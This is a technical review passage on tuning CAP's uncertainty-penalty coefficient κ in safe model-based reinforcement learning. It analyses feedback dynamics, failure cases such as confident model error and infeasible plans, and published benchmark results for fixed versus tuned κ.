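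Rare accidents make κ harder to tune. Suppose an episode costs 500 with a probability of 5% and nothing otherwise, and the limit is 20. The expected cost is 25, so the policy is infeasible. With α = 0.01, each accident-free episode lowers κ by 0.2 and each accident raises it by 4.8. The chance of 20 accident-free episodes in a row is 36%, and such a run lowers κ by 4. The penalty is therefore weakest after a long run without accidents.

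Averaging over several episodes smooths these jumps but can't make up for a lack of data. In this example, even an average over 475 episodes has a standard error of 5, as large as the excess it is supposed to detect. CAP's whole HalfCheetah run has only 100 episodes. Averaging also delays the feedback, which makes oscillation more likely.

A proportional term needs such a filter more than the plain rule does. When Sohrabi and colleagues trained a classifier under fairness constraints, their controller was unstable without a moving average because its proportional term amplified the noise in the measured violations. With a long moving average, the controller reduced the largest violation faster than plain gradient ascent did.

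Tuning the multiplier on predicted cost is riskier than tuning it on measured cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) reports that a multiplier tuned from a learned cost estimate failed to produce safe policies because the estimate was biased. The method instead uses the real cost of each training episode, and tuning was stable in practice when the learning rate was low enough.

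### The same κ does less as uncertainty shrinks

As before, a plan that uses the whole limit C has a real cost of about C − κU + b, where U is the plan's total uncertainty and b is how much the model underestimates its cost. The right coefficient is therefore κ* = b/U. Both κ* and the gain g, which is approximately equal to U, change as the agent learns.

If b and U are both 10 early in training, κ* is 1, and α = 0.05 gives a loop gain of 0.5. Suppose b later falls to 2 and U to 0.5, as could happen if the ensemble grows overconfident. Then κ* rises to 4, but the gain falls to 0.025, so κ needs 27 episodes to cover half the distance from 1 to 4. The damage is limited because the excess cost is 1.5 at κ = 1 and can never exceed b.

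κ drifts downward when U has a minimum above zero. If u includes the environment's randomness, b can go to zero while U doesn't, so κ has to fall towards zero to compensate. Ma and colleagues also observed a downward trend in κ in the gridworld, even though u shrinks with data there. Their starting value explains some of this, because the search begins near the largest κ that leaves the problem solvable.

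The gain can also jump. When κ falls far enough for an unfamiliar plan to meet the cost limit, U may rise from 0.5 to 10 between two episodes, and a step size that suited the familiar plan is then 20 times too large.

Dividing u by its current average keeps the gain steady but stops the penalty from shrinking as the model improves, so feedback has to shrink it instead. Making the step size proportional to 1/U also keeps the gain steady, and it lets the penalty shrink as the model improves. No published work has tested either change in CAP.

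### When violations happen where the models agree

If the models agree on a wrong prediction, u is low for the plan that breaks the limit. A rising κ then rules out safe but uncertain plans long before it rules out that one, as in the earlier comparison with the Lagrangian agent. In the log, κ rises while the cost stays above the limit and u is low on the executed plans.

A navigation experiment shows that a stronger uncertainty penalty can fail to reduce collisions. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, simulated a robot that sensed its surroundings only through a 32-beam distance sensor and had to avoid eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The planner minimised the distance to the goal plus a weight times the disagreement within an ensemble. With weights of 0, 1 and 5, the robot collided in 26%, 30% and 34% of 200 episodes. Wang attributes this to the penalty steering the robot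 towards predictable places, which in narrow corridors were often close to obstacles.

If collisions do rise with the weight, g is negative, and a rule that raises the weight after each collision would increase the collision rate every time. But the evidence for a rise is modest. If the episodes are treated as independent, the difference of 8 percentage points is about 1.7 standard errors, and Wang reports no test of it. Wang also describes disagreement as anti-correlated with safety, but its correlation with collision risk was only 0.108.

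The experiment also differs from CAP in that disagreement was the planner's only safety term, while CAP's planner limits the predicted cost as well. When Wang replaced disagreement with a small network trained on past collisions, the rate fell to 14%, and using the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle brought it down to 1%. The result is therefore mainly evidence against using uncertainty in place of a cost prediction. Wang limits the claim to partially observed tasks with abrupt costs and expects uncertainty penalties to work better elsewhere.

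Wang recommends checking a risk signal against real outcomes before using it, and rejecting it if the correlation is below 0.3. For an inflated cost, the relevant outcome is the prediction error, because the predicted cost already covers the known risk. A designer could record U and the gap between real and predicted cost for each episode. If the gap doesn't grow with U, no value of κ will fix the violations, and a fixed margin below the limit or a better model is more promising.

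### A high κ can block the data that would lower u

The penalty keeps the agent away from uncertain plans, so their uncertainty u stays high and the penalty keeps applying. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) shows this avoidance on a simulated four-legged robot. Policies trained in the model with a stronger penalty on reward visited states with lower uncertainty and earned less predicted reward. The benefit was a smaller gap between predicted and simulated reward. The penalty was fixed in each run, so the experiment doesn't show whether adjusting it through feedback would have let the agent try uncertain plans again.

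Under a positive limit, slack can lower κ until the robot tries a new behavior. Suppose the robot keeps to a familiar gait with a real cost of 140, and a faster gait has a predicted cost of 146 and a total uncertainty of 10. With the limit at 152, the faster gait passes only when κ is at most 0.6. If κ starts at 5 and α is 0.01, the familiar gait's slack of 12 lowers κ by 0.12 per episode, and the robot tries the faster gait after 37 episodes. That trial may break the limit, but it produces data that reduce u.

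The optimiser affects how quickly κ falls. If the plain rule with α = 0.1 started from the fixed κ of 10 used on HalfCheetah, where the cost was 5.4, it would cut κ to zero after one episode, removing the penalty. Adam would lower κ by about 0.1 per episode and need 90 of the run's 100 episodes to reach 1.

With a zero limit, cost can never fall below the limit, so κ never decreases to let the agent try unfamiliar plans. The agent can try them only if the model becomes more confident, either because data from familiar states also reduce its uncertainty about nearby ones or because the predicted chance of a skid falls. A positive limit doesn't always help. If a familiar plan already uses the whole limit, the error is zero and κ doesn't change, even if an unfamiliar plan would earn more reward at the same cost.

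SOOPER breaks the loop by rewarding the agent for visiting uncertain states while keeping a cautious policy ready to take over. In an appendix, Wendl and colleagues show that the average loss of reward per episode still goes to zero when the agent has to learn the rewards and costs. CAP has no such bonus, so it deliberately explores uncertain plans only when κ is low.

### When no plan meets the limit

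When CAP's planner has too few feasible candidates, it selects for the lowest inflated cost instead. The resulting cautious plan usually incurs less cost than the limit, so κ falls and feasible plans reappear.

The coefficient κ doesn't correct itself if even the cautious plan breaks the limit. Suppose the limit is 152 and the robot has two plans, whose predicted costs are accurate. The first costs 160 with an uncertainty of 10, and the second costs 190 with an uncertainty of 4. When κ is below 5, the planner picks the first plan because it has the lower inflated cost (predicted cost plus κ times uncertainty). That plan exceeds the limit by 8, and κ rises in proportion to the excess. Once κ passes 5, the planner switches to the second plan, the excess grows to 38, and κ rises almost five times as fast. At very high κ, the planner minimises uncertainty and almost ignores predicted cost.

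OmniSafe's planner can reach this state at a small κ, because it scales both the penalty and the cost to a full episode of 1,000 steps. With a limit of 25, an average κu above 0.025 per step makes a plan infeasible even if its predicted cost is zero. The library logs the number of feasible plans, the inflated costs and the size of u, so a designer can tell this case apart from confident error. If κ rises and no plans are feasible, the penalty or the limit is the problem. If many plans are feasible and u is low, the models probably share the same error.

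An upper bound on κ stops it from running away, and a value for the bound can be calculated from the planner's candidate plans. A plan with predicted cost ĉ and total uncertainty U is feasible only if κ is at most (C − ĉ)/U, so the largest such ratio among the candidates is the highest κ that leaves any plan feasible. For a slow plan with a predicted cost of 140 and an uncertainty of 3, the ratio is 4. To leave the planner 50 feasible plans to choose from by reward, the cap would be the 50th largest ratio. This cap is derived from the constraint and has not been tested. Violations can still occur with the cap in place, so a κ that stays at its cap should trigger an alarm or a fallback policy.

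Advice on capping a Lagrange multiplier λ doesn't apply to the uncertainty coefficient κ, because a very large λ makes the agent minimise cost, as intended, while a very large κ makes it minimise uncertainty. *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (2021) notes that the ideal multiplier is infinite in states with no safe action, and clips it at a maximum. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives how high that maximum must be for any reduction in cost to outweigh any gain in reward. With rewards of up to 1, γ = 0.99, 100 steps, a smallest cost difference of 1 and a smallest probability of 1%, its formula gives about 27,000.

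A capped coefficient also needs protection against windup, in which the stored sum of errors keeps growing after the coefficient reaches its cap. This can happen in OmniSafe's PID controller when both of its normalisation options are off, because it then caps the multiplier but not the sum. Suppose κ were tuned this way, with a cap of 5 and an integral gain of 0.01. After 40 episodes with the cost 50 above the limit, the sum would be 20. If the cost then dropped to 10 below the limit, the sum would fall by 0.1 per episode, and κ would stay at its cap for about 150 more episodes (ignoring the other two terms). The simpler update in OmniSafe's CAP clips κ itself, so windup can arise only from momentum in the optimiser.

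Another remedy is a leak, which subtracts a small share of κ at every update and so lets it fall even under a zero limit:

κ ← max(0, κ + α(J_c − C − νκ)).

The loop now settles at J_c = C + νκ, which is above the limit whenever κ is positive. With α = 0.01, ν = 1 and a limit of zero, κ halves after 69 episodes without a skid, but it settles at 1 only if the car averages one skid per episode. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a similar quadratic term to the objective for λ. With this term, the optimal multiplier for a fixed policy changes continuously as the cost crosses the limit, instead of jumping from zero to its cap. The paper also bounds the excess cost that the term causes.

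Resetting κ to zero as soon as the constraint holds with room to spare suits it poorly. Sohrabi and colleagues describe such resets for Lagrange multipliers, where they are called dual restarts, and warn that noise can trigger them by mistake. With one episode per update, a single lucky episode would remove the whole penalty. If the cost limit is zero, the reset would never happen, because the cost can't go below zero.

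## Does a tuned coefficient do better than a fixed one in experiments?

In 2021, Ma and colleagues found that tuning κ during training usually gave a better balance of reward and safety than the fixed values they tried, though not the fewest violations. But on one of the two tasks in a later benchmark of OmniSafe's version of CAP, the agent with a tuned κ earned less than half the reward of the same planner with no penalty.

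### One hundred random gridworlds

Ma and colleagues compared the tuned κ with four fixed values in 100 random gridworlds, with 30 rounds of planning in each. The table gives averages over the worlds, plus or minus one standard deviation. The last column shows how many of a run's 30 policies exceeded the cost limit.

| κ | Return | Cost (limit 0.1) | Policies over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 0.494 ± 0.061 | 0.098 ± 0.006 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
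| 0.1 | 0.454 ± 0.074 | 0.089 ± 0.006 | 0.7 ± 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.468 ± 0.071 | 0.091 ± 0.009 | 2.2 ± 5.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.468 ± 0.069 | 0.094 ± 0.010 | 6.0 ± 8.0 |
| 0 | 0.500 ± 0.064 | 0.097 ± 0.008 | 10.2 ± 10.1 |

This is the strongest result in favour of tuning. The tuned agent earned almost as much reward as the agent with no penalty, and the difference is smaller than its standard error. It also earned about 9% more than the agent with κ = 0.1 (roughly four standard errors). A fixed κ above 0.1 might have eliminated the remaining violations, but it would probably have reduced reward further.

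The fixed values did badly because no single value suited every world. From the second round on, their average cost was below the limit, but violations kept accumulating. At κ = 0.1, the mean of 0.7 violations and standard deviation of 2.5 are consistent with about seven worlds having nine or ten violations each and the rest having none. Ma and colleagues also report that the tuned κ changed very differently from world to world.

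However, the tuning rule has two advantages in the gridworld. The first is accurate feedback. Ma and colleagues explain that they estimate the expected cost from a single episode in their larger tasks because they can't compute it exactly there, which implies that the gridworld rule used the exact value. The second is that the agent searches for a starting value of κ separately in each world, so κ is already adapted to the world before any cost feedback arrives. The experiment doesn't include a run that keeps this starting value fixed, so it doesn't show how much the feedback adds.

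### HalfCheetah and the racing task

Training lasted 100 episodes on HalfCheetah and 200 on the racing task. Return and cost are averages over the last ten episodes, and violations are totals for the whole run. The last row shows results for a planner that ignores cost.

| κ | HalfCheetah return | Cost (limit 152) | Violations | Racing return | Cost (limit 0) | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
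| Tuned | 1,456.3 | 144.3 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93.3 |
| 10 | −36.5 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52.0 |
| 1 | 1,092.9 | 111.5 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30.3 |
| 0.1 | 1,774.4 | 179.9 | 70.0 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149.0 |
| 0 | 1,588.0 | 198.1 | 80.0 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184.0 |
| No constraint | 2,330.7 | 344.0 | 78.7 | 40.3 | 202.1 | 194.3 |

In a figure caption, Ma and colleagues claim that the tuned κ strikes a better balance than all the fixed values and "incurs much fewer violations during training". Their table supports the claim about violations only in comparison with κ = 0 and κ = 0.1. On both tasks, the agents with κ = 1 and κ = 10 had fewer violations than the agent with the tuned κ.

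For the racing task, they make a narrower claim in the text, that the tuned agent had the lowest violation rate among the variants that learned to drive. This seems fair, since the agent with κ = 1 earned a return of 6.2, not much better than the 3.9 from random driving. But on HalfCheetah, the agent with κ = 1 clearly learned to run. It earned three quarters of the tuned agent's return and never broke the limit. If a single violation would damage the robot, κ = 1 is the better choice.

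The table doesn't report the number of runs or the spread across them. All the violation counts end in .0, .3 or .7, as averages of whole numbers over three runs would. If there were three runs, the tuned agent had five violations in total on HalfCheetah, too few to estimate its violation rate well.

### Where tuning puts the agent on the trade-off

On HalfCheetah, the tuned run starts at κ = 1, the safe fixed value. The rule lowers κ when the cost is below the limit, which lets the agent run faster. The tuned agent's final cost was 95% of the limit, compared with 73% for the agent that kept κ = 1, and its return was a third higher. The rule worked as intended, but it started from a good value, and Ma and colleagues don't report a run that started from a bad one, such as 0.01.

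A fixed κ of around 0.3 to 0.6 could plausibly have done as well as tuning, but the experiment tested no value between 0.1 and 1. Linear interpolation between the results for those two values gives a return of about 1,420 at a cost of 144.3, and the tuned agent earned 1,456 at that cost. Tuning therefore found a good point on the trade-off between reward and cost without improving the trade-off much.

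On the racing task, the tuned agent had the same return and number of violations as would be expected from choosing a fixed κ at random before training. With a 53% chance of κ = 0.1 and a 47% chance of κ = 1, the expected return is 21.7 with 93.3 violations, which matches the tuned agent exactly. The tuned agent did end with a lower cost, 0.4 skids per episode compared with 1.4 for the random choice. This is consistent with a κ that starts at 0.1 and can only rise because the cost limit is zero. On HalfCheetah, tuning easily beats a random choice between fixed values, which would incur about 37 violations to match the tuned agent's return.

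In two other figures, raising κ made reward and safety both better or both worse, rather than trading one for the other. On HalfCheetah, raising κ from 0 to 0.1 increased the return and lowered the cost, perhaps because the penalty ruled out plans whose reward the model had overestimated. On the racing task, raising κ from 1 to 10 reduced the return and increased the violations. This may be because nearly every predicted step counts as a skid at κ = 10, so the planner can hardly tell safe plans from unsafe ones. With perhaps three runs per value, chance could also explain part of either result.

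The best argument for tuning is that it avoids a sweep over fixed values. Training with all four fixed values produced 150 violations in total on HalfCheetah and about 415 on the racing task, while one tuned run produced 1.7 and 93.3. A careful designer could start the sweep at κ = 10 and work down, which would have caused no violations on HalfCheetah until κ = 0.1, where there were 70. The designer would have to stop at κ = 1 to avoid risking those violations.

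Tuning the coefficient saves much less work if the designer has to run sweeps to choose both the starting value and the step size of the tuning rule. Ma and colleagues don't report how sensitive their results are to either.

### Comparison with model-free methods

Ma and colleagues also compared CAP with three model-free methods, which learn a policy directly from real experience. PPO ignores cost, PPO-Lagrangian adds a tuned Lagrange multiplier, and FOCOPS corrects each policy update to respect the limit. These methods trained for a million steps, while CAP trained for 100,000 on HalfCheetah and 200,000 on the racing task. An episode has 1,000 steps, so the raw violation counts cover 1,000 episodes for the model-free methods but only 100 or 200 for CAP.

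| Task and method | Steps | Return | Cost | Violations | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, CAP | 100,000 | 1,456.3 | 144.3 | 1.7 | 2% |
| HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian | 100,000 | 670.2 | 97.6 | 0 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian | 1 million | 1,436.8 | 150.7 | 108.0 | 11% |
| HalfCheetah, FOCOPS | 100,000 | 456.0 | 84.6 | 0 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah, FOCOPS | 1 million | 1,591.4 | 160.2 | 202.8 | 20% |
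| Racing, CAP | 200,000 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93.3 | 47% |
| Racing, PPO-Lagrangian | 200,000 | −3.2 | 0.3 | 101.3 | 51% |
| Racing, PPO-Lagrangian | 1 million | −3.2 | 0.0 | 101.3 | 10% |
| Racing, FOCOPS | 200,000 | 16.2 | 3.9 | 172.0 | 86% |
| Racing, FOCOPS | 1 million | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581.0 | 58% |

On HalfCheetah, neither constrained model-free method had any violations in the first 100,000 steps, because neither had yet learned to run fast enough to violate the constraint. Counting violations over the training needed to reach a similar final policy is more informative. PPO-Lagrangian reached almost the same return and cost as CAP, but needed ten times as many steps and had 108 violations. FOCOPS had a higher return, but its final cost was above the limit of 152.

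On the racing task, FOCOPS had the return closest to CAP's. After 200,000 steps, its return was lower than CAP's, its cost was higher and it had almost twice as many violations. PPO-Lagrangian had no violations after its first 200 episodes because the car had stopped driving. In an appendix, Ma and colleagues say that CAP had more violations than PPO-Lagrangian on this task, but their table shows slightly fewer for CAP.

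These results are good evidence for planning in a learned model, but little evidence about tuning κ. With κ fixed at 1, the same planner had no violations on HalfCheetah and a far higher return than either constrained model-free method had reached by 100,000 steps, so most of the reduction in data comes from the model.

### The OmniSafe benchmark

OmniSafe's *Model-based Algorithms* reports results for CAP on two navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In tasks of this kind, a robot with distance sensors has to complete an objective while avoiding hazards (*SB-TRPO*, 2025). The robot is a simple point in PointGoal and a car in CarGoal. Each method was trained for a million steps with five random seeds and a cost limit of 1.00.

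| Method | PointGoal reward | PointGoal cost | CarGoal reward | CarGoal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with no constraint (PETS) | 27.66 ± 0.07 | 49.16 ± 2.69 | 33.07 ± 1.33 | 61.20 ± 7.23 |
| Constraint, no penalty (CCEPETS) | 24.98 ± 0.05 | 1.87 ± 1.27 | 27.60 ± 1.21 | 1.03 ± 0.29 |
| Constraint and tuned κ (CAPPETS) | 9.45 ± 8.62 | 0.64 ± 0.77 | 23.33 ± 6.34 | 0.48 ± 0.17 |
| Planner guided by a learned policy (SafeLOOP) | 22.94 ± 0.72 | 0.04 ± 0.07 | 22.09 ± 0.30 | 0.16 ± 0.15 |

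CAP's planner extends the one in the second row. According to OmniSafe's *model based*, a companion page that lists the settings, both planners look seven actions ahead, repeat each action five times and start their search with the same variance. The comparison therefore comes close to isolating the penalty's effect, but it compares a tuned κ with κ = 0, not with a fixed positive value.

CAP kept its average cost within the limit on both tasks, while the planner without a penalty exceeded it on PointGoal and was almost exactly at it on CarGoal. CAP earned much less reward than that planner on PointGoal. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the five seeds, the loss is about four standard errors on PointGoal and 1.5 on CarGoal. CAP's reward also varied far more between seeds than any other method's in the table, so some runs probably learned the task much better than others.

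On PointGoal, SafeLOOP earned more than twice CAP's reward at a much lower cost, so an agent can keep cost low without giving up most of the reward.

For comparison, *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports a reward of 18.5 and a cost of 23.0 on PointGoal for TRPO-Lagrangian, a model-free method trained for ten million steps under a cost limit of 25. The benchmark of planners uses special versions of the tasks for model-based methods, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the planner was already doing well without a penalty, so there was little for the penalty to improve.

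### Why CAP does worse in this benchmark

Part of the answer may be that the benchmark reports only results from the end of training. Its table shows results after a million steps, ten times the data in the HalfCheetah runs, and doesn't count violations during training. In the gridworld, the agent with κ = 0 also had a final cost within the limit on average, and the penalty's safety benefit showed only in the number of violations over the whole run.

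OmniSafe's version also leaves less room for model error, because it calculates the cost from the predicted observation with a known function, while Ma and colleagues' networks had to learn the cost. Even without a penalty, the constraint removed 96% of the unconstrained planner's cost on PointGoal and 98% on CarGoal. On HalfCheetah, the agent with κ = 0 still ended 30% above the limit.

The type of cost may also matter. On HalfCheetah the cost is speed, so a more cautious robot can run more slowly and still earn reward. A robot that has to cross a field of hazards to reach its goal may earn almost nothing if it keeps to predictable movements.

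The strict limit makes the size of κ critical. OmniSafe's planner scales plan costs up to 1,000 steps, so an average penalty of just over 0.001 per step makes a plan infeasible under a limit of 1.00, even if its predicted cost is zero. If too few plans are feasible, the planner's fallback rule ignores reward, which would produce the low reward and low cost seen on PointGoal.

The tuning rule recovers slowly from such a state. An episode's cost can be at most 1 below the limit, but an early episode's might be 49 above it. Under the plain rule, the agent would then need 49 zero-cost episodes to reverse the resulting increase in κ. A limit of 25 would let κ fall much faster. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) describes 25 as the threshold in earlier work on Safety Gym. When that study lowered the limit to 0, Lagrangian methods trained unstably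 and failed to reach a reasonable reward.

Another possible cause is the settings of the tuning rule. OmniSafe tunes κ with the same update code as its Lagrangian methods. Its guide to those methods warns that they are sensitive to the starting value and the learning rate, and that large values of either can reduce reward. The page of benchmark settings discusses action repeats, search variance, planning horizon and two temperature parameters, but not the starting value or learning rate of κ.

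There may also be a programming error. The planner calculates one penalty for each simulated trajectory and copies it to every network's prediction, but tracing the array indices suggests that the copies end up in the wrong places. With 500 candidate plans, five networks and one simulated run per network, plan 12 would receive the average penalty of plans 2, 102, 202, 302 and 402 instead of its own.

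If so, raising κ would add a roughly equal amount to every plan, plus some noise. The penalty would act like a lower cost limit and no longer steer the agent away from uncertain plans. This conclusion comes from reading the published code, not running it, and the benchmark may have used another version. A test with two plans of known uncertainty would show whether it is correct.

Ji and colleagues say they tested OmniSafe's algorithms in Safety Gym and on speed-limited robots to confirm that the results match the original papers, but the model-based benchmark includes neither of CAP's two larger tasks. Running OmniSafe's version of CAP on HalfCheetah with the original settings would show whether the task or the implementation explains more of the difference.

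### Later papers rarely test CAP

Published comparisons with CAP from 2024 to 2026 seem to be rare or nonexistent. Papers with similar tasks use other baselines. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024), for example, compares its model-based method, CERL, with LAMBDA, which plans in a learned model under a Lagrangian constraint, and with the model-free CPO. LAMBDA and CPO needed about 1.5 million steps to satisfy the constraints, while CERL was safe during learning.

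*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) tests its method on PointGoal and CarGoal with camera images and compares it with a Lagrangian version of DreamerV3, which is also model-based. It reports that model-based methods typically converge on Safety Gym tasks within one to two million steps. OmniSafe's runs stopped at one million steps, so CAP's weaker runs might still have been improving.

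Other benchmarks focus on model-free methods. *SB-TRPO* compares ten such methods with a cost limit of zero. *CRAX* (2026) tests its main baselines on eight tasks at several levels of difficulty. PPO with a plain Lagrange multiplier was the only baseline to meet every cost limit on the two harder levels, while a version with PID control was less conservative. These results are relevant to how a cost weight should be updated, but none of these baselines has an uncertainty penalty.

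Two studies compare a fixed coefficient with an adjusted one, although neither study tests κ. *OSIL* (2026) trains an agent to imitate recorded behaviour while avoiding unsafe examples. On one navigation task, an adaptive Lagrangian coefficient consistently gave lower costs than a fixed one, but the results were sensitive to its value. This agrees with CAP's results, including the caveat that tuning has its own settings.

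*Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* keeps its cost weight fixed during training, partly to encourage exploration, and adjusts it at test time. The robot made fewer safety errors in the tests than during training. The adjusted weight may not explain all of this improvement, because the tests also used the final policy and took its average actions instead of sampling them randomly.

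### Comparisons that are still missing

The most useful missing experiment is a finer and fairer comparison with fixed values. On HalfCheetah, it would include κ = 0.3 and κ = 0.5 and run the tuning rule from several starting values. Another run could fix κ at its average from a tuned run. If that agent did as well as the tuned one, the tuning rule would help mainly by finding the right level, not by changing κ during training.

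Nobody appears to have published how κ changes over a long run. Ma and colleagues show its values only for the 30 rounds of the gridworld, averaged over worlds. OmniSafe offers the raw data from its benchmark. If the data include logs of the CAP runs, they could show whether the agent in PointGoal ran out of feasible plans and whether κ ever came down again.

The effect of the optimiser is also unknown. CAP's larger experiments used Adam to update κ, and Ma and colleagues report no run with the plain update rule printed in their algorithm, so the results don't validate that rule. A proper test would compare Adam with the plain rule, using the best step size for each, and measure both the number of violations and the final cost.

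There is also no direct test of a tuned κ against a calibrated one. SPiDR and SOOPER were tested only with fixed coefficients, and CAP's fixed values were round numbers with no stated link to the model's measured error. A stronger baseline would fix the margin at, say, two standard deviations of the predicted total cost and recalibrate that standard deviation after each round. The tuned and calibrated agents would need the same model, planner and amount of data. The comparison should also report how far each violation exceeded the limit, because on HalfCheetah the planner with no constraint had slightly fewer violations than the one with κ = 0 but a much higher cost.
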